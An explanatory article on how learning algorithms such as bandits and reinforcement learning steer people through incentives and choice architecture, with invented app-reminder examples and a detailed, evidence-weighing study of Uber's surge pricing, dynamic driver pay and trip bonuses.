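# Algorithms that learn to steer people through incentives and choice architecture

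## How a learning system comes to influence people's choices

Online platforms make many small decisions that affect what people do, including how much a driver earns for the next trip, which video comes first in a list, and when a phone notification arrives and what it says. Staff once made most of these decisions, but learning algorithms now make many of them. These programs try different actions on real users, record the responses, and shift towards whatever raises a score, such as the number of trips completed or days active. Steering means changing what people do, by any means and for good or ill.

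Algorithms that learn to steer people combine ideas from behavioural economics, which studies how prices and presentation affect decisions, and machine learning, which offers ways to find out by trial and error which price or presentation works. Philosophers disagree about when steering becomes manipulation, but the algorithms work the same way in either case.

### Incentives, choice architecture and nudges

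A school cafeteria that halves the price of apples is using an incentive, which is a change in what an option pays or costs. If it keeps the price the same and moves the apples from the bottom shelf to eye level, it is using choice architecture, which is how someone presents, orders, times and preselects options, apart from what those options pay or cost.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term with their 2008 book *Nudge*. Harvard Law School's *Intelligent Design*, an article about the book, quotes their definition of a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food or cutting a price is not. A pre-ticked box for travel insurance is a nudge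 if one click clears it. A subscription that takes a minute to start but an hour on the telephone to cancel does not meet the definition, because it is hard to get out of.

Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to improve people's lives, but the definition of a nudge doesn't require this. *Choice Architecture* (2012), a chapter they wrote with John Balz, mentions restaurant menus that use bold type to push dishes about to spoil, and mortgage brokers whose pressure can ruin their clients.

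Money and presentation are hard to separate, because an incentive works only on people who notice it. The same chapter describes telephones at the INSEAD business school in France that display the running cost of a long-distance call without changing the tariff. It suggests that a thermostat announcing the hourly cost of cooling would probably change behaviour more than a quiet rise in the price of electricity. In a driver's bonus, the sum is an incentive, while the progress bar, the deadline and the timing of the offer are choice architecture, and a platform can tune all of them.

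Someone also has to choose the goal of the tuning. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a director of school food services who discovers that the order of the dishes changes what children eat. She could arrange the food to leave the children best off, shuffle it at random, copy what they would choose on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximize profit. Copying the children's own choices is hard, even though it sounds the most respectful, because what they choose depends on the order and there may be no independent choice to copy.

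If the director lets a learning system arrange the shelves, she has to express her aim as a number that the system can record. That number is the objective (machine-learning researchers call it the reward), and a system that adjusts its own actions to raise it is an optimizer. Profit is easy to read off a till, but the children's health in twenty years is not, so it is tempting to settle for something the till does record.

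### From A/B tests to learning algorithms

The simplest tool is the A/B test. A company splits its users at random, shows version A to one group and version B to the other, keeps each user in the same group on later visits, and compares the groups on some measure. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the version.

*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on online experiments, describes how an employee of Microsoft's search engine Bing suggested longer ad headlines in 2012. No one had singled the idea out as promising, and it sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve,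 and the share is closer to 10 to 20% in heavily tuned products such as Bing and Google. Because designers are so bad at predicting which ideas will work, they rely on the measure to choose among them, so it needs to be a good one. Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that using revenue alone could lead a search engine to fill its pages with ads. Bing's own score therefore weighs revenue against signs of user experience, such as sessions per user.

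After an A/B test, a person reads the result and decides what to do. A bandit does the reading and the switching automatically. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payouts. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out the basic procedure, which repeats for every new user or message:

1. The algorithm picks an action from a fixed set, for instance one of several headlines or prices.
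2. It observes the response to that action, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It does not observe what another headline would have got from the same reader.
3. It updates its estimate of how well that action works.
4. It favours actions with high estimates but goes on trying the others now and then. This is exploration. Without it, a good headline that failed on its first few readers would never get another chance.

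One common rule for balancing these steps is Thompson sampling. For each action, the algorithm keeps a range of success rates consistent with the results so far. It draws one rate at random from each range and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with few trials has a wide range, so the algorithm still picks it sometimes. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the algorithm picks the weaker actions less often. Google (2013), describing the bandit in Google Analytics, simulated 500 tests of an original page with a 5% success rate against a variation with 4%. The bandit found the better page in 482 of them and finished on average 172 days sooner than a conventional test.

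A bandit can also use context, meaning facts about the current user such as device, location or past behaviour. Since what works on one user may fail on another, it then learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in which situation, rather than a single best action. People can write policies too ("remind everyone at eight in the evening"), but a learned policy can treat a million users in thousands of different ways without anyone having to specify each one.

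Reinforcement learning is a broader method than the bandit, which looks only for the action with the highest expected immediate result, *r*. It trains a policy to maximize the expected sum of results over many steps, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …, usually with smaller weights on later results. Each action may change the situation in which the next is taken, so the policy can accept a smaller result now for a larger total.

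### An invented example: two reminders

Suppose an exercise app sends one reminder a day and uses the number its users open to measure success. Users open a plain reminder, "Your workout is ready," 4% of the time. They open one that plays on guilt, "You let yourself down yesterday," 6% of the time. The app's bandit algorithm starts with no information about either reminder.

After 100 sends of each, a typical record would be 4 opens against 6. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, is then about 3 percentage points, larger than the gap itself. Thompson sampling would already lean towards guilt, with roughly three in four of the next sends, but the plain reminder would still get plenty of use. After 1,000 sends of each the gap is about 2 standard errors and the guilt-inducing reminder takes some 98% of the traffic. After 10,000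 of each, with 400 opens against 600, the standard error is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0031,

or 0.31 percentage points. The gap of 2 points is about 6.5 times as large. Chance almost never produces such a gap, and the bandit sends practically everyone the guilt-inducing version.

The system stores two labels, with a count of sends and a count of opens for each. Nothing in it represents guilt, and the arithmetic would be the same if the messages differed only in the colour of a button. It adds 1 to the same total whether a user was glad of the push or opened the app to stop feeling bad.

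Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* describes this limit from the company's own practice. A bandit maximizes the metric it receives "while remaining blind to everything else", and in fifteen years of experiments Spotify has seen such optimization raise one number while something unmeasured declined. For that reason, its testing product, Confidence, leaves bandits out of product experiments. Spotify does recommend them where feedback is fast and a poor choice does each user little harm, such as when choosing email subject lines by open rate. The two reminders appear to fit that description. But whether they are harmless depends on how people feel after months of such messages, which an open rate does not measure.

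### Why the time horizon matters

In the basic bandit model, the response to an action depends only on that action, not on earlier ones. In Slivkins's pricing example, each customer either buys or doesn't, then leaves forever. But app users come back, and one message may affect how they respond to the next.

The example can be extended with invented opt-out rates. Each plain reminder prompts 0.2% of its recipients to switch off notifications, and each guilt-inducing reminder prompts 0.5%. Users sent only plain reminders then receive an average of 500 before switching off notifications and open 20 of them, while users sent only guilt-inducing reminders receive 200 and open 12. A bandit scored on immediate opens still picks the guilt-inducing reminder. Given enough data, reinforcement learning that counts opens over the user's whole time with the app would pick the plain one.

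*Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper by Google researchers, studied a real case of this kind. It measured how the ads people see on search pages change their later inclination to click on ads, and found that the quality of the earlier ads drives the change. According to Greg Linden's *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the paper, more ads bring in more money at first, but their average quality falls and people learn to ignore them. Google took this long-term effect into account and halved the advertising on mobile devices, which benefited both the company and its users.

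A reminder can also change what people want. Imagine a third reminder that users open only 3% of the time at first, but which after thirty days leaves them so uneasy about missing a workout that they open 8% of later ones. Over 300 days, ignoring users who switch reminders off, the plain reminder gets 12 opens per user and this one about 22. A bandit would drop it within weeks, but reinforcement learning could keep it because the unease it causes leads to more opens later. The result would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the general point about systems that optimize long-term engagement (measured use of a service). The usual metrics don't account for such shifts, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score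 well if the user stayed engaged.

Bandits also change people, since a month of guilt-inducing messages has a lasting effect whichever algorithm sends them. However, a bandit scored on immediate responses gets no credit for that change, so it has no incentive to pursue it. Bandits can also be scored over much longer periods. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a shift across many platforms towards judging recommendations over longer periods, and cites podcast recommendations scored on engagement over the following 60 days.

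Learning over long horizons is also hard because the amount of interaction data required grows with the horizon, as *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. According to *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), even a system built to plan for the long term may favor immediate rewards if users change slowly and the signal is noisy. The paper adds that this problem can probably be solved. A platform's use of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that its system has learned to change people, and finding out requires examining what the system does.

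### Designed and learned influence

A copywriter who writes "You let yourself down yesterday" because she expects guilt to work has designed a trick. Training might instead produce a policy of messaging people late at night, two days after a missed workout, if they have recently stopped replying to friends in the app. No one proposed this policy, and perhaps no one at the company could say why it works. It is learned exploitation if it works through a predictable weakness in how people decide and against their interests.

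*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) makes a related distinction between choice architects, who apply qualitative principles such as the rule that first impressions count for more, and choice engineers, who use a quantitative model of how people choose to search for the arrangement it predicts will influence them most. The engineer still picks the goal and the model, but the search determines the arrangement.

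Most real systems combine choices made by people with choices learned in training. In the reminder example, a person wrote both messages and chose opens as the objective, and the algorithm only selected between the messages. With a context-sensitive policy, training also determines who gets which message and when. If a language model writes the messages, training can also shape the wording, leaving people to set only the objective and any limits the company wants.

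Whether a trick was designed or learned affects what an investigator can find. A designed trick may leave mock-ups, emails and a test plan with someone's name on it, whereas a learned one may exist only as numbers in a model and a pattern in the logs. A company can then sincerely say that nobody intended the trick, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because the company chose the score and could have checked what raised it.

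### Questions to ask of any such system

Five questions separate the cases that look alike from outside:

- What does the system optimize? "Engagement" is too loose an answer, since opens today and days active over a year can favour opposite policies.
- What does it control? A system that sets pay has a different hold on people from one that picks between two sentences.
- What did it learn, and what did people write into it? A striking interface may contain no learning at all.
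- What effect did anyone measure, and where? An effect in a simulation is not yet an effect on people, and one in a laboratory may vanish in the field. The most useful field evidence often comes from a holdout group, users whom the company randomly keeps off a policy. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of A/B tests a day, use holdout groups to measure what many interventions add up to over time.
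- Who gained and who lost? In the reminder example the app gained 2 opens per 100 messages. Its records contain nothing on whether anyone exercised more.

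## Uber's surge pricing and its move to algorithmic driver pay

Uber drivers decide when to open the app, where to wait and which trips to accept, so the company has to steer them through what it pays and what it shows them. For years its main tool was surge pricing, a temporary rise in fares that drivers could see on a map. Since 2022 in many American cities, and since 2023 in Britain, Uber has also set drivers' pay separately for each trip, using a method it does not fully disclose. Economists have studied surge pricing closely, often from inside the company. The newer system has received less scrutiny, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from records that drivers had to request under privacy law.

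### How surge pricing works

When a concert ends, hundreds of people may request a car within ten minutes where only thirty drivers are free. At ordinary fares, riders quickly take the nearby cars, and the app starts sending drivers from across the city. Those drivers spend their time traveling to distant pickups instead of carrying passengers, which leaves even fewer cars free. Economists call this a wild goose chase. Surge pricing prevents it by raising fares in an area while requests exceed available drivers. Some riders delay the trip or take a bus, and the extra pay gives drivers elsewhere a reason to come.

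Drivers who are logged in but not on a trip see the surge on a heat map, with a number over each busy area. The extra pay is an incentive, and the map that displays it is a form of choice architecture.

For a long time the surge figure was a multiplier. A label of "1.6x" meant that standard fares for trips from that area went up by 60%, so a long trip brought a larger bonus than a short one. Around 2019 Uber switched to a flat sum. A label of "$7.8" meant $7.80 on top of the standard fare regardless of the trip's length, except for some adjustment on very long trips.

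### Why the multiplier rewarded refusing trips

Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, show that the switch changes which trips are worth accepting. They look for a pay rule under which a driver who wants the highest long-run hourly earnings would accept every trip. If demand never changed, pay proportional to trip length would work, because every trip would pay the same per minute and drivers would gain nothing by waiting for a better one. This rule fails when there are surges, because a trip's pay depends on conditions when it begins, even if the surge ends five minutes later.

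Suppose a driver normally earns $0.60 a minute, a surge has doubled that rate, and the surge will end in ten minutes. (The numbers are invented and leave out waiting between trips.) If she takes a ten-minute trip, she earns $12, then makes $24 from 40 minutes of trips at the normal rate, for a total of $36. A 50-minute trip that begins during the surge pays double throughout, so she earns $60 in the same time. She is better off refusing the short trip if she has a fair chance of getting a long one before the surge ends.

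Now suppose the surge adds $12 to any trip. The short trip pays $18, and she then earns another $24, for a total of $42. The long trip pays $30 plus $12, also $42. Waiting for a long trip gains her nothing and costs her 60 cents a minute.

The two totals match exactly only because this surge ends when the short trip does. In a longer surge she could finish the short trip and collect the $12 again, so she might refuse long trips instead. Garg and Nazerzadeh therefore derive a more complicated formula that makes accepting every trip the best strategy in their model. During a surge, this formula pays more per minute for short trips than for long ones, and a flat sum has roughly the same effect. In their numerical tests, the flat sum removed the reason to refuse trips under more conditions than the multiplier did, but not under all of them. Records from RideAustin, another ride-hailing service,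 also favoured the flat sum.

Outside a surge, the multiplier causes the opposite problem. Drivers can earn more by turning down long trips, because a long trip at the ordinary rate may keep them busy through the next surge. In both cases, the rejected trips go to other drivers, and riders may wait longer.

The driver in this model knows the length of each trip in advance, can refuse trips without penalty, and calculates perfectly. Uber steers her by changing what trips pay, without exploiting psychological quirks. The switch also doesn't require a learning algorithm. People analysed a model of driver behaviour and used it to choose a pay rule, much as Dan and Loewenstein's choice engineers would.

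### What drivers do when they can see the map

Real drivers calculate less well, and the surge map makes a large difference to them. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), researchers at Uber, studied an outage that hid the map from some of the company's drivers in ten major cities while others could still see it. They treated the outage as a natural experiment and used difference-in-differences, which compares how behaviour changed among drivers who lost the map with how it changed over the same period among those who kept it. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as rain, cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of the map, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

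Seeing the surge map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. It drew them towards areas with higher surge and raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%. Surge fares presumably stayed in force for everyone during the outage, so it came close to separating the effect of the map from the effect of the fares, which few field studies of pay do.

The 70% figure is the top of a range and covers only earnings on surged trips. It also comes from comparing drivers who could see the map with drivers who could not. When everyone has the map, part of that advantage should disappear, because two drivers can't pick up the same passenger. Lu and colleagues also suggest that the map shortens waits and benefits both riders and drivers. This is plausible, but they infer it from where drivers went and what they earned.

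In a 2016 study of Uber's trip records, Chen and Sheldon found that drivers extend their sessions when surge pay is high. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers go home once they reach a daily income target.

Uber was involved in all three of these studies. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California. He and Garg, then at Stanford, thank Uber's driver-pricing team, including Sheldon and Lu, and present their theory as the foundation for its new design. Chen had been Uber's head of economic research. These links gave the researchers access to logs that outsiders could not get, and nothing in the methods looks biased. But a company can choose not to publish awkward results, so the published studies may not represent all that Uber knows.

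### Who gains from surge pricing

A driver may earn more on surged trips and still be worse off overall, if fares at other times are lower than they would be under a uniform price. Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, examines this possibility using Uber data from Houston in the spring of 2017. In his model, riders decide whether to request a trip, drivers decide when to work and where to go, and a matching system determines how long everyone waits. He compares surge pricing with a uniform price that Uber chooses.

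The effects of surge pricing in Houston were not measured directly but estimated with a model fitted to field data, which simulated the city without surge pricing. For every $100 of gross revenue, surge pricing left riders $3.57 better off, while drivers lost 98 cents and Uber lost 50 cents of current profit, for a total gain of about $2.15. Riders at all income levels benefited. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019), put the total gain at 3.66% of gross revenue and the drivers' loss at 1.63%, so the estimates have shrunk but their signs have not changed.

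Among drivers, those who work long hours lose the most, especially women. A 2023 Chinese quasi-experiment, which relied on a change that researchers did not randomise, found a similar split. According to the South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, surge pricing in Guangzhou and Shenzhen benefited part-timers, who could be selective and were motivated to work more. It discouraged full-timers and reduced their earnings, probably because someone who drives ten hours a day also has to work through slack periods, and at peak times shares the extra money with all the drivers attracted by surge pricing.

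Surge pricing redistributes money in ways that some drivers have reason to dislike. But Castillo estimates that it also lowers Uber's current profits, so the estimates don't suggest that Uber is enriching itself at drivers' expense. Uber may accept lower profits now because satisfied riders come back.

### From a posted price to a private offer

Under Uber's original British system, time and distance determined the price, and Uber kept a fixed percentage of the fare, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more when a surge raised the fare. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how that link ended. In early 2023 Uber brought what it calls dynamic pricing to London, and by the summer it seems to have covered the whole of the UK. The app now calculates the rider's price and the driver's pay separately, using the pickup and drop-off points, the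 time of day, week and year, the chance that either side will cancel, and other inputs that Uber has not disclosed. Under this system of dynamic pay, an algorithm sets the driver's pay for each job, with no fixed relation to time, distance or the passenger's fare.

The exact start of Uber's algorithmic driver pay is disputed. Worker Info Exchange International, which is suing Uber over the system, says on its campaign page *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* that fixed advance prices began in Europe in 2020 and variable commission began in the UK in 2022. Uber made a similar move in the United States in 2022. A spokesman told The Markup, for *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), that the new driver fares depended on base fares, estimated trip length and duration, demand at the destination and surge. He did not answer reporters' question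 about how the algorithm combines these factors.

Surge can therefore continue within dynamic pay, but the two steer people differently. Drivers looking at the same area of a surge map see the same kind of figure, which they can compare with last Friday's and discuss with colleagues. An offer under dynamic pay is private to one driver, who sees neither what the passenger is paying nor what another driver would get for the trip. Uber also bars drivers from asking passengers about the fare. Since the winter of 2024–25 it has disclosed a weekly average of its share, but no figure for individual trips.

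Drivers also have little time to think about an offer. Mehmet, a London driver with almost nine years on the app, describes a six-second countdown in *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), a collection of eleven workers' accounts from Britain's Trades Union Congress. He says journeys that could once have earned him £15 are now offered at £6 or £7.

Upfront offers have the advantage of telling drivers what they will be paid before they accept a trip. A driver in Binns and colleagues' study says Uber rejected his complaint because he had seen the price and accepted it. That reasoning has some force for a single trip, but it is a weaker defence of the whole system, because drivers who can't see the alternatives can't judge whether an offer is good.

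Private offers also make it easier for Uber to experiment. If Uber lowers a posted rate, drivers notice and some leave, but it can test a lower private offer on one trip or one driver without others finding out. The TUC adds that unions no longer have a wage rate to negotiate, which is what they would normally bargain over.

### What drivers' own records reveal

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, used data protection law to get round the secrecy. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made these requests for drivers who had authorised it, and 258 of them volunteered their records. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, with no number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp.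 They also removed names and disguised driver identifiers. The resulting dataset covers more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024 and comes from Uber's own systems, whereas earlier outside audits had mostly relied on screenshots or on watching an app's behaviour.

After inflation, average hourly income fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of that. These figures count all the time a driver was logged in and available, a definition of working time that an employment tribunal adopted and the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger, and by that measure hourly income fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91.

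Dividing pay per logged-in hour by pay per hour on a job implies that drivers were on a job for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and about 53% after it. Had the share stayed at 60%, the lower rate while working would have reduced their pay by about 66 pence per logged-in hour. The total fall was £3.14, so roughly four-fifths of it came from waiting longer for jobs.

Drivers may be waiting longer mainly because there are more of them, not because of the pay formula. At a workshop the researchers held, drivers blamed an influx of recruits, which one driver put at 10,000. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so a surplus of drivers costs it almost nothing, and riders get a car sooner. Dynamic pay could also have lengthened waits by changing which drivers get which trips, but the averages can't separate the two explanations.

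The evidence on how Uber splits the fare is stronger. Its median share rose from 25% to 29%. On some trips it kept more than half, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber has said its average share is stable, and the mean across trips did stay at 25%.

Even if Uber's average percentage per trip stays the same, its share of total fares can rise if it takes a larger percentage of expensive trips. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that on trips with higher fares, Uber took a larger percentage and drivers earned less per minute. They calculate that the amount Uber kept for each hour of a driver's work, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This increase is less certain than the pattern across trips,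 because the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, and the records have no usable passenger fares for the year just before the change.

Uber calculates its share differently, subtracting passengers' discounts and third-party fees. Some of the disagreement over percentages is about who should be counted as paying for the discounts.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

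Comparing volunteers' pay before and after the change cannot show that the change caused the fall. The 258 drivers are a small part of roughly 100,000 in the UK, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation are more likely than others to have had trouble with Uber. More importantly, everyone in the British data moved to dynamic pricing, so there is no similar group on the old system to compare them with. Lu and colleagues had such a group, because some drivers kept the map when others lost it. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time, and drivers may have changed their habits in response to the new pricing.

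Of 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more, so an influx of poorly paid newcomers cannot explain the fall in average hourly pay. The newcomers could still have reduced everyone's pay by making jobs scarcer. Binns and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They attribute the varying split of the fare directly to dynamic pricing but make no such causal claim about hourly pay.

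The evidence that pay became harder to predict is weaker than it looks. To test whether drivers' past experience was still useful, the researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The TUC concludes that predictability collapsed. Yet a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pricing had made old experience worthless, these models should have failed too. Such large swings suggest that the models are fragile, and some of the collapse may come from the method.

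American evidence on how fares are split is consistent with the British evidence but rests on less data. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analysed the trip histories of three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas, covering 50,000 rides in total. Sellers (2026) reports in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* that they kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar in Uber's early years and about 60 cents after pay cuts ahead of its 2019 stock market listing. By 2026 Uber's average share had passed 50% in many US cities. Consumer Reports had volunteers book rides from a selected pool of drivers and found that Uber and its rival Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare.

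### Whether the algorithm learns what each driver will accept

A more serious criticism is that the system finds out how little each person will work for. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, calls this algorithmic wage discrimination. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* describes the idea as apps using a driver's history to work out the lowest pay that driver would take for a ride. The TUC says dynamic pay works by "continually probing what rates workers will accept" and distributing work based on their responses.

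An algorithm could test the market as a whole, learn that £10 is usually enough for a trip across town, and then offer everyone £10. This would not be wage discrimination, which requires the algorithm to offer different people different sums for the same job because of what it has learned about them.

A bandit could do either. Take an invented trip for which the passenger pays £16, and suppose that Uber earns nothing if the driver refuses:

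| Offer to driver | Left for Uber | Typical driver accepts | Uber's expected gain | Driver short of money accepts | Uber's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | £8 | 50% | £4.00 | 75% | £6.00 |
| £10 | £6 | 80% | £4.80 | 85% | £5.10 |
| £12 | £4 | 90% | £3.60 | 95% | £3.80 |

An algorithm with access to each driver's record of acceptances would settle on £10 for the first driver and £8 for the second, even without data on their rent. Without those records, it would pay them both the same.

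Even if Uber did this, it would not by itself be learned exploitation, since accepting £8 when the rent is due may be rational rather than a weakness. The objection to such a policy is that it pays the neediest people least. Mehmet's six-second countdown comes closer to exploiting a weakness, though people, not an algorithm, probably designed it.

None of the evidence critics cite establishes that Uber sets pay by individual behaviour. The most suggestive evidence is a February 2024 call with investors, in which Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, spoke of targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and "behavioral patterns", with the aim of offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Uber's workers took this as an admission. Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'* reports that Khosrowshahi later denied that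 the pricing algorithm uses such patterns. His original words could mean only that the app learns which drivers like airport runs and sends them more of these at the normal rate, but "the right price to the right driver" seems to suggest that Uber was thinking about individual prices.

Drivers have also run their own tests. San Francisco Public Press describes groups who put their phones side by side on a table and saw the app offer them the same ride at different fares. This is good evidence that pay for the same ride can differ between drivers, but it does not explain why. A random A/B test that ignored drivers' histories would produce the same result, and so might offers sent moments apart as conditions changed.

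Consumer Reports found large price differences between identical rides that volunteers booked at about the same time, and argued that supply and demand could not fully explain them. Uber replied that fares follow market conditions in real time and that the tests did not precisely control for when each request was sent. In its *Pricing Principles one pager*, Uber also promises not to use personal data to personalise prices for individual consumers. Neither the tests nor the promise covers driver pay. *US Algorithmic Transparency 2026*, Uber's guide to its algorithms, explains that the company combines fixed rules with machine learning, for example when it chooses which nearby driver to offer a trip. Uber could use machine learning to make that choice and still pay all drivers by the same rule.

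Sellers takes one finding in Sherman's study as proof that the algorithm is "pricing workers". On 100 nearly identical trips over one 60-mile route, the insurance and operating expenses that Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. The rider's price and the driver's pay explained the variation, while the day, time and type of service did not. Reported costs were highest when fares were high and pay was low. This is a good reason to distrust the reported costs, which behave like a balancing item between the fare and the driver's pay. But all 100 trips had the same driver, so they can't show that Uber pays some drivers less than others based on their past behavior.

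One pattern in the British data is weak evidence against strong personalisation of pay. Drivers whose hourly pay held up under dynamic pricing tended to have slightly higher acceptance rates than those whose pay fell, whereas the opposite might be expected if Uber paid willing drivers less. However, drivers who accept more offers also wait less, which could make up for lower offers.

The other hint is that Binns and colleagues' prediction models, when trained and tested within the same year, scored 0.86 in both 2022 and 2023 and 0.89 in 2024. If the variables describe trips and not drivers, the features of a trip explain pay as well under dynamic pricing as they did before. Large adjustments for individual drivers would have lowered the score. Smaller ones could still exist, and a consistent 5% cut would matter to a full-time driver.

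A proper test would compare the offers different drivers get for similar trips at the same time and place, including the offers they refuse. It would also check whether drivers who accept low pay one month get lower offers the next, a pattern that random differences between drivers would not produce. Uber has the records to run this test on all its drivers, while outsiders have at most the records that drivers volunteer.

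In September 2026 Stichting WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (2026) reports the foundation's allegation that Uber's technology is meant to influence drivers' behaviour as well as predict it. The foundation is using the GDPR to challenge automated decisions about pay and trip allocation, and the use of drivers' data to train the algorithms. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

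The headline loss of £5,300 a year per British driver comes from Oxera, an economics consultancy that the claimants hired, and is an average over only the drivers who lost income. These were 66.7% of the drivers in the British data, according to the court summary, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers lost income, by an average of €7,508 a year.

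## Trip bonuses and earnings goals for ride-hailing drivers

Surge pricing and dynamic pay change what a driver earns on the next trip. Ride-hailing companies also influence how many more trips she makes before going home, using bonuses for reaching a goal and messages that arrive when she is about to stop. Only some of these methods pay her extra, which matters a great deal when interpreting how she responds.

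### Messages at the end of a shift

In April 2017 Noam Scheiber of the New York Times described how Uber used behavioural science and video-game techniques to keep drivers on the road. When a driver tried to log off, the app might tell her that she was $10 short of earning $330, a total that carried no bonus, and ask whether she was sure she wanted to go offline. Uber also sent new drivers messages encouraging them to reach 25 rides, which earned a signing bonus, because its data scientists had noticed that drivers who got that far were much less likely to quit. This doesn't show that reaching 25 rides makes people stay, since those who dislike the work tend to leave earlier. The app also offered drivers their next trip before they had finished the current one. Shen (2017), in *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers*, a summary for Fortune, compares this to the way Netflix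 loads the next episode.

Uber replied that "any driver can stop work literally at the tap of a button". That is true, but people can refuse any nudge, and being able to stop doesn't show whether the messages keep drivers working longer than they would otherwise choose. Offering the next trip before the current one ends is the hardest practice to judge, because it makes carrying on the default but also reduces unpaid waiting, which accounted for most of the fall in British drivers' hourly income.

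Log-off messages are older than Scheiber's report. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, followed five drivers' forums for nine months and interviewed seven drivers. They reproduce a message that reads "Are you sure you want to go offline?" and, unlike the $330 message, describes nearby demand as very high. Such a message is useful to a driver if it is correct. But when one driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when everything was dead, support staff answered that predictions from earlier years would never be 100% accurate.

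Bonuses for reaching a goal are still common. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes weekly targets as typical of meal-delivery platforms. The Rideshare Guy's undated guide for drivers, *How Behavioral Scientists Help Gamify the Driver Rideshare Experience*, lists Uber's Quest bonuses, status tiers at Uber and Lyft, progress meters and timed challenges as current. It is less clear whether the $330 message is still in use, because the accounts of it predate Uber's 2018 rebuild of its driver app.

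### What a trip bonus pays

Uber calls its bonus Quest, and Lyft sets its drivers "challenges". In its older form, a Quest pays a fixed sum to a driver who completes a set number of trips within a few days. Let *f* be the ordinary pay for a trip, *B* the bonus, *N* the target and *n* the number of trips she has already made. If she reaches the target, each remaining trip is worth, on average,

*f* + *B* / (*N* − *n*).

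Suppose a driver earns $10 a trip and gets a $100 bonus for completing 50 trips. The bonus averages $2 a trip, within the range of $1.50 to $2.25 that The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Quests Are Changing* gives for the older Quests. At the start, each trip is worth $12. As she completes trips, the same $100 is spread over fewer remaining ones, so each is worth $13.33 after 20 trips and $60 after 48.

A driver who keeps working near the target may therefore just be calculating what the remaining trips are worth. Suppose that by Saturday she is tired enough that a trip is worth making only if it brings in $15. With 20 trips done, she should stop, because the other 30 would bring in $400, including the bonus, and she would want $450 for them. With 48 done, she should make two more for $120, then stop, since the 51st trip pays $10 again. The money fully explains this burst of work, though to an observer,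 stopping exactly at the goal looks like a fixation on the number.

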